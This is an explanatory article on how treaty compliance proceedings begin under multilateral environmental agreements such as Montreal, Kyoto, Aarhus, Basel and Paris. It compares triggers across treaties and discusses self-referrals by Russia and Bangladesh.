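# Who can start treaty compliance proceedings: states themselves, other parties, secretariats and the public

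## What are treaty compliance proceedings, and what does it take to start one?

Through treaty compliance proceedings, the states in a treaty examine whether one of them is meeting its obligations and decide what to do if it is not. These proceedings are best known in environmental law, where a standing committee usually does the examining. A case begins when a state, the treaty's staff or sometimes a member of the public uses a right to start one, or when an event defined in the rules occurs.

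A multilateral environmental agreement is a treaty on an environmental matter that many states can join. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Basel Convention covers trade in hazardous waste, and the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement deal with climate change. The Espoo Convention requires states to assess projects whose effects may cross a border, and the Aarhus Convention requires them to give people environmental information, a say in decisions and access to justice. Voigt and Foster (2024) point out in *Non-Compliance Mechanisms or International Courts* that compliance committees have also spread to other fields, including trade, finance and disarmament.

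The highest body of such a treaty is the meeting of the parties (in some treaties, the conference of the parties), the assembly of all states bound by the treaty. According to *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* (Fitzmaurice, 2024), this body makes the final decision on compliance in most treaties. The secretariat is the permanent staff, which collects states' reports, handles correspondence and arranges meetings.

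The compliance committee sits between the two, examining cases and recommending what to do. Such committees have roughly one to two dozen members, according to *Compliance Mechanisms Under Selected Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a survey of nineteen treaties by Rose, Kurukulasuriya and colleagues for the UN Environment Programme in the mid-2000s. Members often serve as individual experts, but the members of the Montreal Protocol's committee are states, which send representatives. The division of labour also varies. The Paris Agreement's committee, for example, chooses measures itself and reports to the parties once a year.

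### A case from start to finish

A committee's non-compliance procedure is its written rules for receiving, examining and closing cases. The Montreal Protocol's procedure, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), has fixed deadlines, which make a hypothetical case easy to follow.

Suppose Arland believes Belmark is importing more of a controlled refrigerant than its limit allows. On 1 March Arland writes to the secretariat and encloses customs figures, because a complaint needs corroborating information. The secretariat has two weeks to send Belmark a copy. If the copy leaves on 15 March, Belmark's reply is due by 15 June, though circumstances can justify a longer period. If no reply arrives, the secretariat sends a reminder. It must pass the file to the committee as soon as it has the reply, and by 1 September in any case.

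The committee normally meets twice a year. It can ask for more information, but it can collect information inside Belmark only at Belmark's invitation. Both states may take part in the discussion, but neither may help to draft or adopt the recommendations, even if it holds a seat on the committee. If the committee learns that Belmark's customs officers cannot tell the controlled gas from a legal one, it would probably recommend training, equipment and a timetable for getting back under the limit. The committee exchanges information with the protocol's Multilateral Fund, which pays for such help in developing countries.

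The committee's report must be available to the parties six weeks before they meet, which means by 9 October for a meeting that opens on 20 November. All the parties then decide what steps to call for, and they may depart from the committee's recommendation. A complaint made in March can therefore lead to a decision in November if the committee meets at the right time in between. Otherwise it waits for the next annual meeting. Under Aarhus the wait can be much longer, because the parties meet only every four years (Bechtel, 2025, *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*).

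### How this differs from a lawsuit

Arland might also have a claim before a court or arbitrators. The Montreal procedure does not affect the dispute-settlement clause of the Vienna Convention, the protocol's parent treaty, so both kinds of proceedings can run at once. If they do, the states involved must report the outcome of the legal dispute to the meeting of the parties, which can issue interim recommendations while it waits.

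Consent works differently in courts and in compliance procedures. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Rose and colleagues found dispute-settlement clauses in fifteen of the nineteen treaties they studied, but few that let one state force another into a binding ruling. The main exceptions were the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the related agreement on fish stocks. States normally consent to compliance procedures in advance, which Fitzmaurice describes as a general authorisation, given once, for a whole series of later acts. In the imagined case, Belmark can decline to answer, but the file still goes to the committee.

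A court's judgment is final and binds the parties to the case, but a committee's findings are generally not binding. Fitzmaurice allows only one possible exception, the enforcement branch of the Kyoto Protocol's committee. Schneider and Andrusevych (2026), in *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, hold that findings bind all parties once the meeting of the parties has endorsed them. They call that status undisputed, which is too strong given what other specialists write. Still, a finding that every other party has endorsed is awkward to ignore whatever its legal status, and Fitzmaurice herself considers such decisions very effective in practice.

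A lawsuit settles a dispute between particular states, usually after the harm is done, while a compliance procedure is meant to get a state to meet its obligations again, if possible before much harm occurs. The Basel committee's founding text describes its work as "non-confrontational" and "preventive". One reason for this approach is that states often break environmental treaties because they lack the staff, money or equipment to keep them. Another is that a duty to protect the ozone layer is owed to every party, so no single state is the obvious claimant.

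Courts and non-compliance procedures offer different remedies because they serve different purposes. In the *Chorzów Factory* case of 1928, the International Court's predecessor held that a state must wipe out the consequences of its wrongful act, and the present court has awarded compensation for environmental damage. Rose and colleagues found no non-compliance procedure that truly included compensation. The usual response under these procedures is facilitative, meaning that it helps the state comply through advice, money or planning. However, the Montreal parties can suspend a state's rights under the protocol, and the Aarhus parties can issue a caution or suspend rights and privileges, according to Clement's *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*. Only three of the nineteen treaties in the survey allowed trade sanctions.

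Foster and Voigt (2024) argue in *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties* that governments choosing between a committee and a court face a trade-off, because committees are quicker and cheaper but need more follow-up and have looser time limits.

### The routes to a committee

A trigger is a rule that lets a named actor or a defined event start a case before a compliance committee. There are six main triggers.

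- A self-referral is a case that a state starts about its own difficulty in complying. The Montreal version is for a state that has made its best efforts in good faith and still cannot meet its obligations in full.
- A party-to-party complaint is a case that one or more parties start about another party. Romania started one in 2004 over a canal that Ukraine was building in the Danube Delta, an example that Bendel and Suedi (2024), in *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees*, discuss.
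- A secretariat referral comes from the treaty's permanent staff, who usually act on what they find in national reports or on the absence of a report.
- A committee initiative is a case that the committee opens itself, on information that has reached it. The Espoo committee did this with Armenia, and the UN Economic Commission for Europe, or UNECE, which hosts that treaty, published the findings.
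- An automatic trigger opens a case when a defined event occurs, without anyone choosing to accuse. If a state fails to submit its national climate plan under the Paris Agreement, the committee takes the matter up.
- A communication from the public is a complaint by an individual or a non-governmental organisation. In June 2006 a Lithuanian residents' association, Kazokiskes Community, brought one against the European Community under Aarhus, according to the committee's findings in UNECE (2008).

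The terminology varies. In Aarhus files, a "submission" comes from a state, a "communication" from the public and a "referral" from the secretariat. Beyond these six possibilities, the guide to Aarhus in ISHR's *UNECE* lists requests from the meeting of the parties and referrals from a special rapporteur who protects environmental defenders.

### What a trigger rule settles

The rules for starting proceedings have to specify who may start them, about whose compliance with which obligations, on what evidence, and after what preliminary steps. Even when many actors may use a route, strict requirements on the other points can make it almost unusable.

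A treaty may let any party complain about any other, or it may limit who can complain through a standing requirement. Under the Cartagena Protocol, which covers genetically modified organisms, a state can complain about another only if it is directly affected by the alleged breach or likely to be.

Compliance cases concern parties to the treaty, since only parties have obligations under it. One complaint failed partly because it did not name the parties concerned. In 2006 South Africa, acting for a large group of developing countries, complained to a branch of the Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee about states whose progress reports were six months late. The complaint did not name these states, although South Africa sent it to all fifteen of them, and the branch did not proceed. Bendel and Suedi find this too strict, because it was clear which states South Africa meant.

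Some triggers cover the whole treaty, while others cover a short list of duties. The automatic trigger under the Paris Agreement covers four failures: not communicating or maintaining a climate plan, not submitting a mandatory report, not taking part in the multilateral review of progress, and not supplying required information on climate finance. All four concern submitting information or taking part in a review, rather than how much a country's emissions fall.

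The Montreal rule requires corroborating information. This standard is low on paper, but it is harder to meet for a state that has felt no effects of the breach at home and knows little about what happens inside the other country. Lack of corroboration was another reason the Kyoto branch rejected South Africa's complaint.

Proceedings may also require preliminary steps, which can take longer than anything else. Before the Montreal secretariat refers a suspected breach, it may ask the state for an explanation, and the state has three months to respond, or longer if circumstances require. The secretariat refers the matter if the state does not respond, or if administrative action or diplomatic contacts do not resolve it. Members of the public who write to the Aarhus committee must say whether they have tried the remedies available at home and, if not, why not. The committee takes such remedies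 into account unless they are unreasonably slow or plainly ineffective. It also rejects communications that are anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable, according to a practical guide by Landmark Chambers (2013).

### Counting cases

How often each route has been used depends on what one counts. Bendel and Suedi, for example, treat South Africa's complaint as one use of the party-to-party route. The same complaint counts as fifteen uses if each state concerned is counted as a separate file, and as none if only complaints that a committee examined on their merits are counted.

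One dispute can also produce several files, and the dispute over the Danube canal produced three. Romania took the canal to both the Espoo and Aarhus committees, and the Aarhus committee also received a communication from the public about the same project. Schneider and Andrusevych list that communication as C/2004/3, separately from Romania's S/2004/1.

The label "submission by a party" covers both a complaint by one state against another and a state's referral of itself. By 17 October 2024, according to Clement, the Aarhus committee had received 210 communications from the public, 3 submissions by parties, 5 from the meeting of the parties and 4 requests for advice. The public's share is about 95 per cent, and leaving out the requests for advice barely changes it. The three submissions by parties may include self-referrals, and Bendel and Suedi count only two complaints between states under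 Aarhus.

The number of cases received also differs from the number decided. Bechtel puts the number of findings adopted on communications from the public at more than 90 in 2025, which is probably fewer than half of the communications received. Schneider and Andrusevych's collection cannot be used to count either, because it leaves out findings that only repeat earlier interpretations.

The largest uncertainty is how to count routine reviews, in which committees check whether all parties have reported. Treaties classify this work differently. The Espoo committee's report in UNECE (2008) has separate headings for the general review of implementation, for submissions and for the committee's own initiative. A draft procedure on the Aarhus model in UNECE (2006) likewise separates individual cases from the monitoring of reporting duties. Some agenda items involve no accusation. For example, the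 Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* records that Armenia asked the Montreal committee to approve a change to its baseline data on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, and that the committee wanted more information first. A tally that includes every such request and every late report noted in a routine review will show far more activity by secretariats and committees than one limited to cases opened against a named state.

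## Which treaties let whom start a case?

The Montreal Protocol's procedure allows three of the six triggers: a complaint by another party, a referral by the secretariat and a self-referral. Its text is a useful baseline because negotiators of later treaties kept the self-referral almost unchanged but disagreed about the rest.

Under paragraph 1 of the text published by the Ozone Secretariat, one or more parties with "reservations" about another party's implementation may put them in writing, with corroborating information. They need not talk to the other state first or show that the breach harms them. Paragraph 3 gives the secretariat a narrower power, covering only possible breaches it notices while preparing its report to the parties. Paragraph 4 lets a state refer itself if it has made "best, bona fide efforts" and explains what it believes caused the problem.

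Paragraph 2 sets the time limits in the Arland example: two weeks to send the complaint on, three months for the reply and six months for the file to reach the committee. Under the earlier version, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, the secretariat sent the committee the complaint together with the reply. It had no deadline if the reply never came, so a state could in principle have stalled a case by not replying. In 1998 the parties added the six-month limit and a reminder after three months to prevent this.

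Paragraph 3 sets no deadline for the secretariat's own inquiries, so a secretariat that prefers diplomacy can continue talks for as long as it thinks they might work. A self-referral has no waiting period, and the committee considers it as soon as practicable.

Under the Montreal Protocol, the meeting of the parties can also ask the committee for recommendations on possible non-compliance, and the committee can consider "any other information" on compliance that the secretariat receives and forwards. An environmental group cannot file a case, but it can write to the secretariat, with no guarantee that the committee will consider the information.

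### Fifteen treaties side by side

The table lists the treaties in the order their parties agreed on the rules. The entries for Montreal, Kyoto and Stockholm are based on the procedures themselves, and those for Basel on its parties' decisions and its secretariat's account. The remaining entries are only outlines. The authoritative wording is in the decisions that adopted the rules. UNEP's *Compliance-Related Texts and Decisions of Selected Multilateral Environmental Agreements* reprints many of those made before late 2010.

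| Treaty and subject | Rules agreed | Who may start a case | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 1992, revised 1998 | The state itself; any other party; the secretariat | Best efforts before a self-referral; corroborating information for a complaint; an inquiry before a secretariat referral |
| UNECE air-pollution convention | 1997 | The state itself; any other party; the secretariat | Close to Montreal |
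| Espoo Convention (cross-border impact assessment) | 2001 | The state itself; any other party; the committee | Corroborating information for a complaint |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 2001, adopted 2005 | The state itself; any other party; expert review teams, through their reports | Corroborating information for a complaint; a preliminary check of everything except self-referrals |
| Aarhus Convention (information, participation, justice) | 2002 | The state itself; any other party; the secretariat; the public | The committee takes domestic remedies into account; a state could opt out of public communications at the start, for up to four years |
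| Basel Convention (hazardous waste) | 2002, secretariat trigger since changed | The state itself; a party directly involved with the other; the secretariat | Notice and consultation before a complaint; three months' consultation before a secretariat referral, which can concern only a few duties |
| Cartagena Protocol (genetically modified organisms) | 2004 | The state itself; a party affected, or likely to be | The committee also follows up missing national reports |
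| Protocol on Water and Health (UNECE and the World Health Organization) | 2007 | The state itself; any other party; the secretariat; the public | Close to Aarhus |
| CITES (trade in endangered species) | 2007 | Mainly the secretariat; states can raise their own problems or another's | No formal complaint procedure; a general standing committee handles cases |
| Minamata Convention (mercury) | 2013 | The state itself; the committee, from national reports; the conference of the parties | No complaints between states |
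| Paris Agreement (climate) | 2018 | The state itself; the committee | The committee must act on four listed failures; it needs the state's consent to take up persistent inconsistencies in reported information; no complaints between states |
| Rotterdam Convention (trade in hazardous chemicals) | 2019 | The state itself; a party directly affected, or likely to be; the committee | Consultation before a complaint; the committee's own power covers certain duties to supply information |
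| Escazú Agreement (information, participation, justice in Latin America and the Caribbean) | 2022 | The state itself; another party; the public | The treaty calls for a non-judicial, non-punitive process |
| Stockholm Convention (long-lasting toxic chemicals) | 2023 | The state itself; a party that is or may be affected; the committee, from national plans and reports | A complaining state should consult first |
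| High seas agreement (marine biodiversity) | Not yet | No agreed rule | The first conference of the parties meets in January 2027 |

Self-referral is the only trigger found in every set of rules, although under CITES it amounts to an early warning. Montreal's paragraph 4 covers a state that "is unable" to comply fully, while the Stockholm Convention procedure covers one that "is, or will be" unable. Basel's wording is similar to Stockholm's, so under both a state can ask for help before it has broken any rule. Kyoto has no best-efforts condition. UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) allows any party to raise a question of implementation "with respect to itself".

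### Who may complain about another state

Under the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols, any party with corroborating information can bring a case against any other, even if it has noticed nothing wrong at home. Most of the later global treaties require some link between the two states, and the kind of link varies.

According to the Basel Convention secretariat's summary of the rule, a party may complain if it has concerns about, or is affected by, a failure to comply by another party "with whom it is directly involved" under the treaty. Suppose Belmark ships hazardous waste to Corland without the required paperwork. Corland is directly involved because it received the waste, and it would not have to prove any pollution, since a concern about the failure is enough. Arland, which only read about the shipment, probably is not directly involved, however strong its evidence.

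Under Cartagena, a state can start a case against another only if the other's failure affects it or is likely to. Rotterdam is stricter and requires the actual or likely effect to be direct. An importing state that received a chemical without the proper notice would easily meet this test. A state that merely objects to sloppy export controls elsewhere would struggle to, because "directly" rules out the general interest that every party has in the treaty working.

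Stockholm has the loosest standing requirement of the three. A party can complain if it "is affected or may be affected" by another party's difficulties in complying. Because the treaty deals with chemicals that last for years, spread over long distances and build up in living things, almost any party could argue that careless disposal elsewhere may affect it. The committee has not had to rule on how far that argument goes, so for now the requirement may exclude hardly any party.

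Several treaties also require the two states to talk first. A Basel party that intends to complain "shall inform" the other, and both "should then try" to settle the matter through consultations. Stockholm uses only "should" for the consultations. Neither treaty sets a deadline for them or lets the accused state block a complaint by refusing to take part. The main burden is on the complaining state, which has to announce its intention and go through a round of bilateral talks before any committee is involved. Under Montreal the order is reversed, and the other state may first hear of the matter from the secretariat.

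Committees can reject some complaints without examining them in full. Under Kyoto, one of the committee's two branches had three weeks to check that a question rested on sufficient information and on the protocol's requirements, and that it was neither trivial nor ill-founded. Self-referrals were exempt from this check. Stockholm's committee may drop submissions that are trivial or manifestly ill-founded. As written, this rule also covers a state's submission about itself. A Stockholm complaint must also name the specific obligations at issue and include substantiating information, whereas a self-referring state supplies such information "where possible".

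### What a secretariat or committee can open

The parties to the Basel Convention have changed the secretariat's power to start cases more than once. At first, the secretariat could refer only difficulties with the annual report that every party must submit. By 2008, the committee had handled no cases about individual states. It attributed this partly to money and misunderstanding of its purpose, but also to the fact that neither it nor the public could start a case and the secretariat's power to do so was too narrow. It then recommended that it be allowed to open cases itself and that the secretariat's power be widened.

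The parties agreed only to widen the secretariat's power to start cases, and only for a trial period. The secretariat could already start a case over a state's duty to submit an annual report. The new wording, which a later decision of the Basel Convention parties quotes and renews, added four more duties: designating a contact point and a competent authority, notifying the state's own definitions of hazardous waste, notifying any import bans, and passing on changes to such information. In each case, the secretariat first had to spend three months trying to resolve the matter with the state.

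The secretariat never used three of these additions, which covered waste definitions, import bans and changes of information. The Basel Convention parties noted this in a 2019 decision and let that part of the trigger lapse. Their reasoning also applies well outside hazardous waste. A state has to notify an import ban only if it has one, so when no notification is on file, the secretariat cannot tell whether the state is in breach or has no ban. But every party must submit an annual report, so the secretariat can tell from its own records when one is missing.

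Under the Basel Convention, the secretariat kept the power to refer cases of missing contacts and missing reports, but the committee never gained the right to start cases itself. The convention's *Overview and Mandate* page still lists only self-referral, complaints by one party about another and a "limited" secretariat trigger.

Some committees can open cases themselves, but how much this matters depends on the limits on that power. Espoo's committee has the broadest power of those in the table, because it may take up possible non-compliance that it becomes aware of from any source. The Rotterdam committee can only pursue a short list of duties to supply information, such as naming a national authority. The Paris committee must act in the four cases described earlier, so that trigger is automatic. The committee may also look into significant and persistent inconsistencies in what a state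 has reported, but only if the state agrees.

Stockholm falls between Espoo and Rotterdam. Its committee must examine the parties' national implementation plans and reports, "considering all their obligations", and identify questions about compliance. This review covers every treaty obligation, but the material comes from the states themselves. The secretariat cannot start a case. It forwards submissions within fifteen days, and the committee may consult it and request information from it.

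The Stockholm Convention entered into force in 2004, but its parties agreed on this compliance procedure only in 2023. The committee held its first meeting online in November 2025. At its second, in June 2026, it raised questions about 23 parties' designation of their country contacts, according to the BRS Conventions' *Historic First Joint Session Brings Together Compliance Committees* (2026), a press release from the secretariat that serves the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions. Contact designations are neither plans nor reports, so the committee seems to be interpreting its power broadly. The Stockholm Convention calendar listed a third meeting for October, on topics including reports, plans and legislation.

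Under the Kyoto Protocol, outside experts could start a case through their reports. Expert review teams checked the information that developed countries submitted, and the secretariat had to forward any question of implementation in the teams' reports to the compliance committee. A problem recorded in a technical report automatically became a compliance question, so the experts did not have to decide whether to accuse a country.

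Under the Cartagena Protocol, the compliance committee can take on a role that the list of who may bring a complaint does not suggest. A recent decision of the parties, published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, has a section headed "caution" about Belize, Libya and Papua New Guinea, which had not submitted their third or fourth national reports. The committee had already been in contact about the missing reports, and no other state had to claim that it was affected by them.

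### Treaties without state complaints, and treaties open to the public

Neither the Paris Agreement nor the Minamata Convention lets one state start a case about another's compliance. *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* describes how negotiators deliberately left this state-to-state trigger out of the Paris Agreement. The same chapter says at one point that the rules of all compliance committees include such a trigger, which is too broad. Minamata's committee works from self-referrals, national reports and requests from the conference of the parties.

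A party to the Paris Agreement cannot oblige the committee to open a case against another party, but it can still ask hard questions in the multilateral review or object in public. If it believes that a rival has reported false emissions figures, it has no formal way to raise this with the committee unless the rival consents to an examination of inconsistencies.

Only Aarhus, the Protocol on Water and Health and Escazú give the public a right to bring a case. The Aarhus parties limited this right by letting a state declare at the outset that it would not accept communications from the public for up to four years. After that, the public could submit them even if the state objected.

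Under other treaties, the public can supply information but cannot start a case. Kyoto's rules let competent non-governmental organisations submit factual and technical material to the branch handling a question. Under the Espoo Convention, a letter from a residents' group can prompt the committee to act on its own initiative. This comes close to letting the public start a case, but the committee may decline to act. A right to file matters most to a complainant whom the committee would rather not hear, because it obliges the committee at least to decide whether the communication is admissible.

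### Date, region or type of obligation?

The date of a treaty's rules explains part of the pattern. Among the global treaties, Montreal and Kyoto gave every party an unrestricted right to complain about another, under rules settled by 2001. No global treaty in the table has done so since, leaving aside CITES, whose arrangements are looser. Basel, Cartagena, Rotterdam and Stockholm attach conditions to the right, and Minamata and Paris do not include it. Kyoto and Paris make the most telling comparison because both deal with climate change.

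Even Kyoto and Paris are hard to compare directly. Kyoto set binding emission limits for developed countries only, while Paris covers nearly every state and lets each choose its own target. The negotiators who refused to allow complaints under Paris were considering a different kind of agreement, as well as working in a later decade.

Who can start a case varies more with a treaty's region than with its date. The four UNECE treaties in the table let any party file a complaint, whether their rules date from 1997 or 2007, and Escazú's rules, agreed in 2022, appear to do the same. The three provisions that let the public start a case are also all in regional treaties. The table can't show why. Neighbouring states that have long shared institutions may find it easier to accept being accused, or the smaller membership may have made agreement easier.

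But region alone does not determine whether the public can start a case. Espoo and the air-pollution convention belong to the same UN commission as Aarhus, and neither lets the public do so. Aarhus and Escazú exist to give people rights to information, participation and justice, and it would be odd to promise those rights and then leave complaints about them to governments. Water and Health fits this explanation less neatly, though it also deals with services that people use every day. No global treaty in the table has the same purpose as Aarhus, so nobody can say whether the public's right to start a case under Aarhus depends on the subject or on the region.

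The conditions on complaints also depend on the type of obligation. Basel, Cartagena and Rotterdam all regulate things that one country sends to another, so there is usually an identifiable importer or transit state that can complain even if the rules exclude everyone else. In an ozone or climate treaty, the same rule would let either every state complain or none. For secretariats and committees, the main distinction is between duties whose breach is visible in the treaty's own files and duties that someone has to investigate. Basel's parties made that distinction explicitly in 2019. The four failures on the Paris list are visible in the treaty's files, as are breaches of Basel's annual reporting duty, although the two treaties have little else in common.

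Treaties on the same subject can still have different rules, however. Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm all deal with dangerous substances and use the same secretariat. The secretariat can start a case only under Basel, while the committee can raise compliance questions itself only under Rotterdam and Stockholm. Parties that want to adjust a trigger after a few years' experience will also find a decision easier to change than a treaty annex. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* notes that Basel's procedure was set up without a treaty clause providing for one, and its parties have since changed the secretariat trigger by ordinary decision. Rotterdam's rules are in an annex that is part of the treaty. The Government of Canada's *Annex VII to the Rotterdam Convention* (2020) records that they were adopted in Geneva in spring 2019 and entered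 into force for Canada only in November 2020.

The next compliance rules to be decided are those of the high seas agreement, which entered into force on 17 January 2026. The treaty creates an Implementation and Compliance Committee but leaves the committee's rules to the parties. A matrix from the United Nations (2025) set out options for the terms of reference of this committee and four other bodies. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026), negotiators ended their last preparatory session, in March and April 2026, by forwarding a draft that still had brackets around wording not yet agreed.

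The draft covers how the subsidiary bodies would work, but these rules don't determine who may start a case. The bodies would try for consensus and otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority. Accredited observers could attend unless a body voted by two-thirds to close a meeting. One group of countries also wanted compliance committee members to stay out of deliberations about the state that nominated them.

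UNSW's *Financing the high seas* (2026) reports that the high seas treaty has 88 parties and confirms that their first conference will be in January 2027. If the parties follow the global treaties of the past twenty years, they will accept self-referral, let the committee work from national reports, and either restrict or exclude complaints between states. The case for a wider right to complain is stronger for this treaty than for most, because the high seas belong to no state. If complainants had to show that they were directly affected, there might be no one entitled to complain about damage there.

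## When do states report their own non-compliance?

Every set of rules in the table lets a state refer itself, but few have. At least seven have done so under the Montreal Protocol: Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in 1995, Bangladesh in 2006 and Israel in 2025. The true number may well be higher. The Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance by individual parties* lists well over a hundred decisions about named countries, but their titles don't show who started each case.

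The other counts are lower still. The Basel Convention committee had resolved two self-referrals by April 2024. The Aarhus Convention has probably had one, because parties have made three submissions and two of them were complaints about another state.

In the early years of the Montreal committee, the type of breach made a large difference to who raised it. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the reports of the committee's first twelve meetings. The secretariat, the committee and other treaty bodies raised most of the problems with missing data, while the states concerned raised almost all the problems with meeting the limits on chemicals. Some states, including Lithuania and Romania, simply volunteered to discuss their difficulties. The first formal self-referrals came in 1995.

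### Russia and its neighbours in 1995

The Soviet Union joined the Montreal Protocol in 1988 as an industrialised country, with the same duties as its Western counterparts. Russia inherited those duties and, in January 1992, within weeks of the Soviet collapse, ratified an amendment that added to them. Later that year the parties brought the deadlines forward, so Russia had until 1 January 1996 to end nearly all production and use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, and several related substances.

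Russia first warned the other parties to the Montreal Protocol in October 1994 that it might not comply (Werksman 1996, *Compliance and Transition*). In May 1995 it gave the same warning in a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine.

Russia reported that it had stayed within its limits so far only because its economy had collapsed and its factories were producing less. It said the underlying industry had not changed, so it would soon have to hold back output, buy expensive substitutes abroad or break the treaty.

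Russia asked for up to five more years, no new restrictions on its exports of controlled chemicals, and money and technical help. The protocol's Multilateral Fund could not provide the money because Russia did not count as a developing country. Russia was supposed to pay into the fund, and by April 1996 it was more than $54 million behind.

Russia also pointed out that the Soviet Union had ratified the original protocol, and argued that the Soviet collapse was *force majeure*, an event beyond a state's control that can excuse it from performing a treaty. Werksman sees these legal arguments as a bid for sympathy, since Russia did not use them to withdraw from the protocol or suspend it.

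None of the five states had called its statement a self-referral. According to Victor, they had intended to take their request straight to the meeting of the parties. The committee decided that the joint statement and Russia's later letters together amounted to a submission under the self-referral rule. Russia did not protest and sent representatives to the committee's meetings. In December 1995 the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol accepted the committee's reading in *Decision VII/18*.

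Because of that choice of procedure, the committee treated the five-country bloc's request for a political concession as five separate cases. Poland and Bulgaria looked as though they might comply during 1996, so the committee would review their cases later only if they didn't. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine had to write plans for ending their use of the chemicals.

Technical experts advised the committee that Russia might be up to four years late without aid. They also recognised that refusing aid could end CFC use sooner by putting the companies that depended on CFCs out of business. They advised against refusing because thousands of people would lose their jobs and because the parties had supported other countries in difficulty.

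The committee noted that nothing in the protocol allowed the grace period to be extended for a single party, and it left the matter to the meeting of the parties. The committee and Russia also failed to agree on monitoring and trade. The parties then adopted most of the committee's proposals over Russia's objections, formally by consensus, although one state dissented.

Under the decision, Russia could keep exporting to other former Soviet states with industrialised-country obligations, provided it ensured that they did not re-export the chemicals. The decision did not make clear whether Russia could still sell directly to developing countries, which was the lucrative part of the trade.

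The Global Environment Facility, an international fund outside the protocol, had set aside aid for these countries, but with conditions. Before approving further projects in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, it wanted the committee and the parties to approve their plans. Russia would then report on its progress every year, and if questions arose about its reports or conduct, payments were supposed to wait until it had settled them with the committee. These conditions had some effect. Russia did not hand over the full baseline data the committee had been asking for until the case had begun and the committee would not approve a plan without them.

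Russia breached the protocol, as predicted. It reported consumption of 13,955 tonnes for 1996, weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer, and none of it was exempt, according to the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol's *Decision X/26*. Russia never got its five-year grace period, but it expected to need about that long to comply. In 1998 it told the parties that it expected to remain in breach until at least 2000. Meanwhile, the parties reviewed its progress and recognised in the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol's *Decision VIII/25* that it had made considerable progress.

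### How voluntary was it?

Victor concludes that the submission was not "an entirely voluntary act" in any of the five countries, and the circumstances support this. The funder had made further money for three of them conditional on the committee's approval. All but Bulgaria had already been before the committee to discuss a probable breach. As the region's only major CFC producer, Russia could hardly have continued production after the deadline without other states finding out.

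Russia could legally have left the protocol after a notice period, but it stood to lose export markets in developing countries and much of its trade in products containing the controlled chemicals. It also depended on the goodwill of industrialised states that strongly supported the protocol. Russia itself chose to give the early warning, which the committee then turned into a compliance case. Russia's need for outside money gave it a reason to cooperate.

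### The state's calculation

A simple inequality captures the choice. A state does better by reporting itself when

A + L > R + E

Here A is the aid that a state gets only if it comes forward. L is leniency, or how much more gently the parties treat a state that reports itself than one that somebody else exposes. R is the extra loss of reputation from reporting, so it excludes any embarrassment the state would have suffered anyway if the breach had come out. E is the value of the chance that nobody would have noticed the breach.

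The following numbers are invented. Belmark is over its refrigerant limit and has a 50 per cent chance of escaping notice if it stays silent. If the breach becomes public by any route, the embarrassment costs Belmark the equivalent of $4 million. The parties' measures would cost it $6 million if someone else exposes the breach and $3 million if Belmark reports it, so L is 3. Reporting also brings $5 million in aid, so A is 5. Silence would give Belmark a 50 per cent chance of avoiding the embarrassment, so R is half of 4, or 2. It would give the same chance of avoiding the $6 million in measures, so E is half of 6, or 3. L + A is 8 and R + E is 5, so Belmark reports itself.

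Without the aid, the left side falls to 3 and Belmark does not report itself. But if its chance of escaping notice is only 10 per cent, R and E add up to 1, and Belmark reports itself even without the aid.

Russia's position in 1995 combined a large amount of aid with little chance of hiding non-compliance, so it can't show which mattered more. Under the automatic trigger in the Paris Agreement, a state has no chance of hiding a missing report. Reporting its own failure would therefore do it no harm, but it would have no reason to do so unless volunteers received help or better treatment.

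### When there is money on offer

Bangladesh referred itself after its request for money failed. Four companies there used CFCs in medical inhalers, and the government had learned of this only in 2004, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Notification of non-compliance by the Government of Bangladesh* (2006). The inhalers used about 70 tonnes of CFCs a year, about 80 per cent of the country's total allowance under the protocol from 2007.

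In April 2006 the Multilateral Fund's executive committee turned down Bangladesh's request for help to end CFC use in its inhaler factories. The factories had added their capacity after a 1995 cut-off date for funding, and the country's 2004 phase-out plan ruled out any further money for ending CFC use. Bangladesh objected to the cut-off because inhaler makers, unlike other industries, had no CFC-free technology available in 1995. It then notified the secretariat that it expected to exceed its CFC limits in 2007, 2008 and 2009.

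*Decision XXI/17* of the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol records that the fund had approved $6,339,765 by 2009 to help Bangladesh comply. It also set a ceiling of 140 tonnes for that year, although the protocol's own limit was about 87. The self-referral should not be credited with all of this aid and leniency, because the funding total probably includes earlier projects and the parties had been discussing the problems of inhaler-making countries since 2005.

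The Basel Convention has a fund for this purpose, but its experience is harder to reconcile with the idea that money encourages states to report their own non-compliance. A state includes an action plan in its submission, and the committee approves the plan and recommends how much the implementation fund should pay towards it. Colombia, Japan, Norway and Switzerland have contributed to the fund. The recipients are Bhutan, Cabo Verde, the Central African Republic, Eritrea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Oman, Swaziland (now Eswatini) and Togo.

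That makes nine recipients, compared with two resolved self-referrals. No party had complained about another, so the secretariat probably referred most of the nine to the committee. Basel Convention committee papers from 2020 include a submission "by Togo" and another "regarding Liberia", so Togo seems to have reported itself while Liberia did not. Both countries are on the list of recipients, as is the Central African Republic, though the list does not show how its case began.

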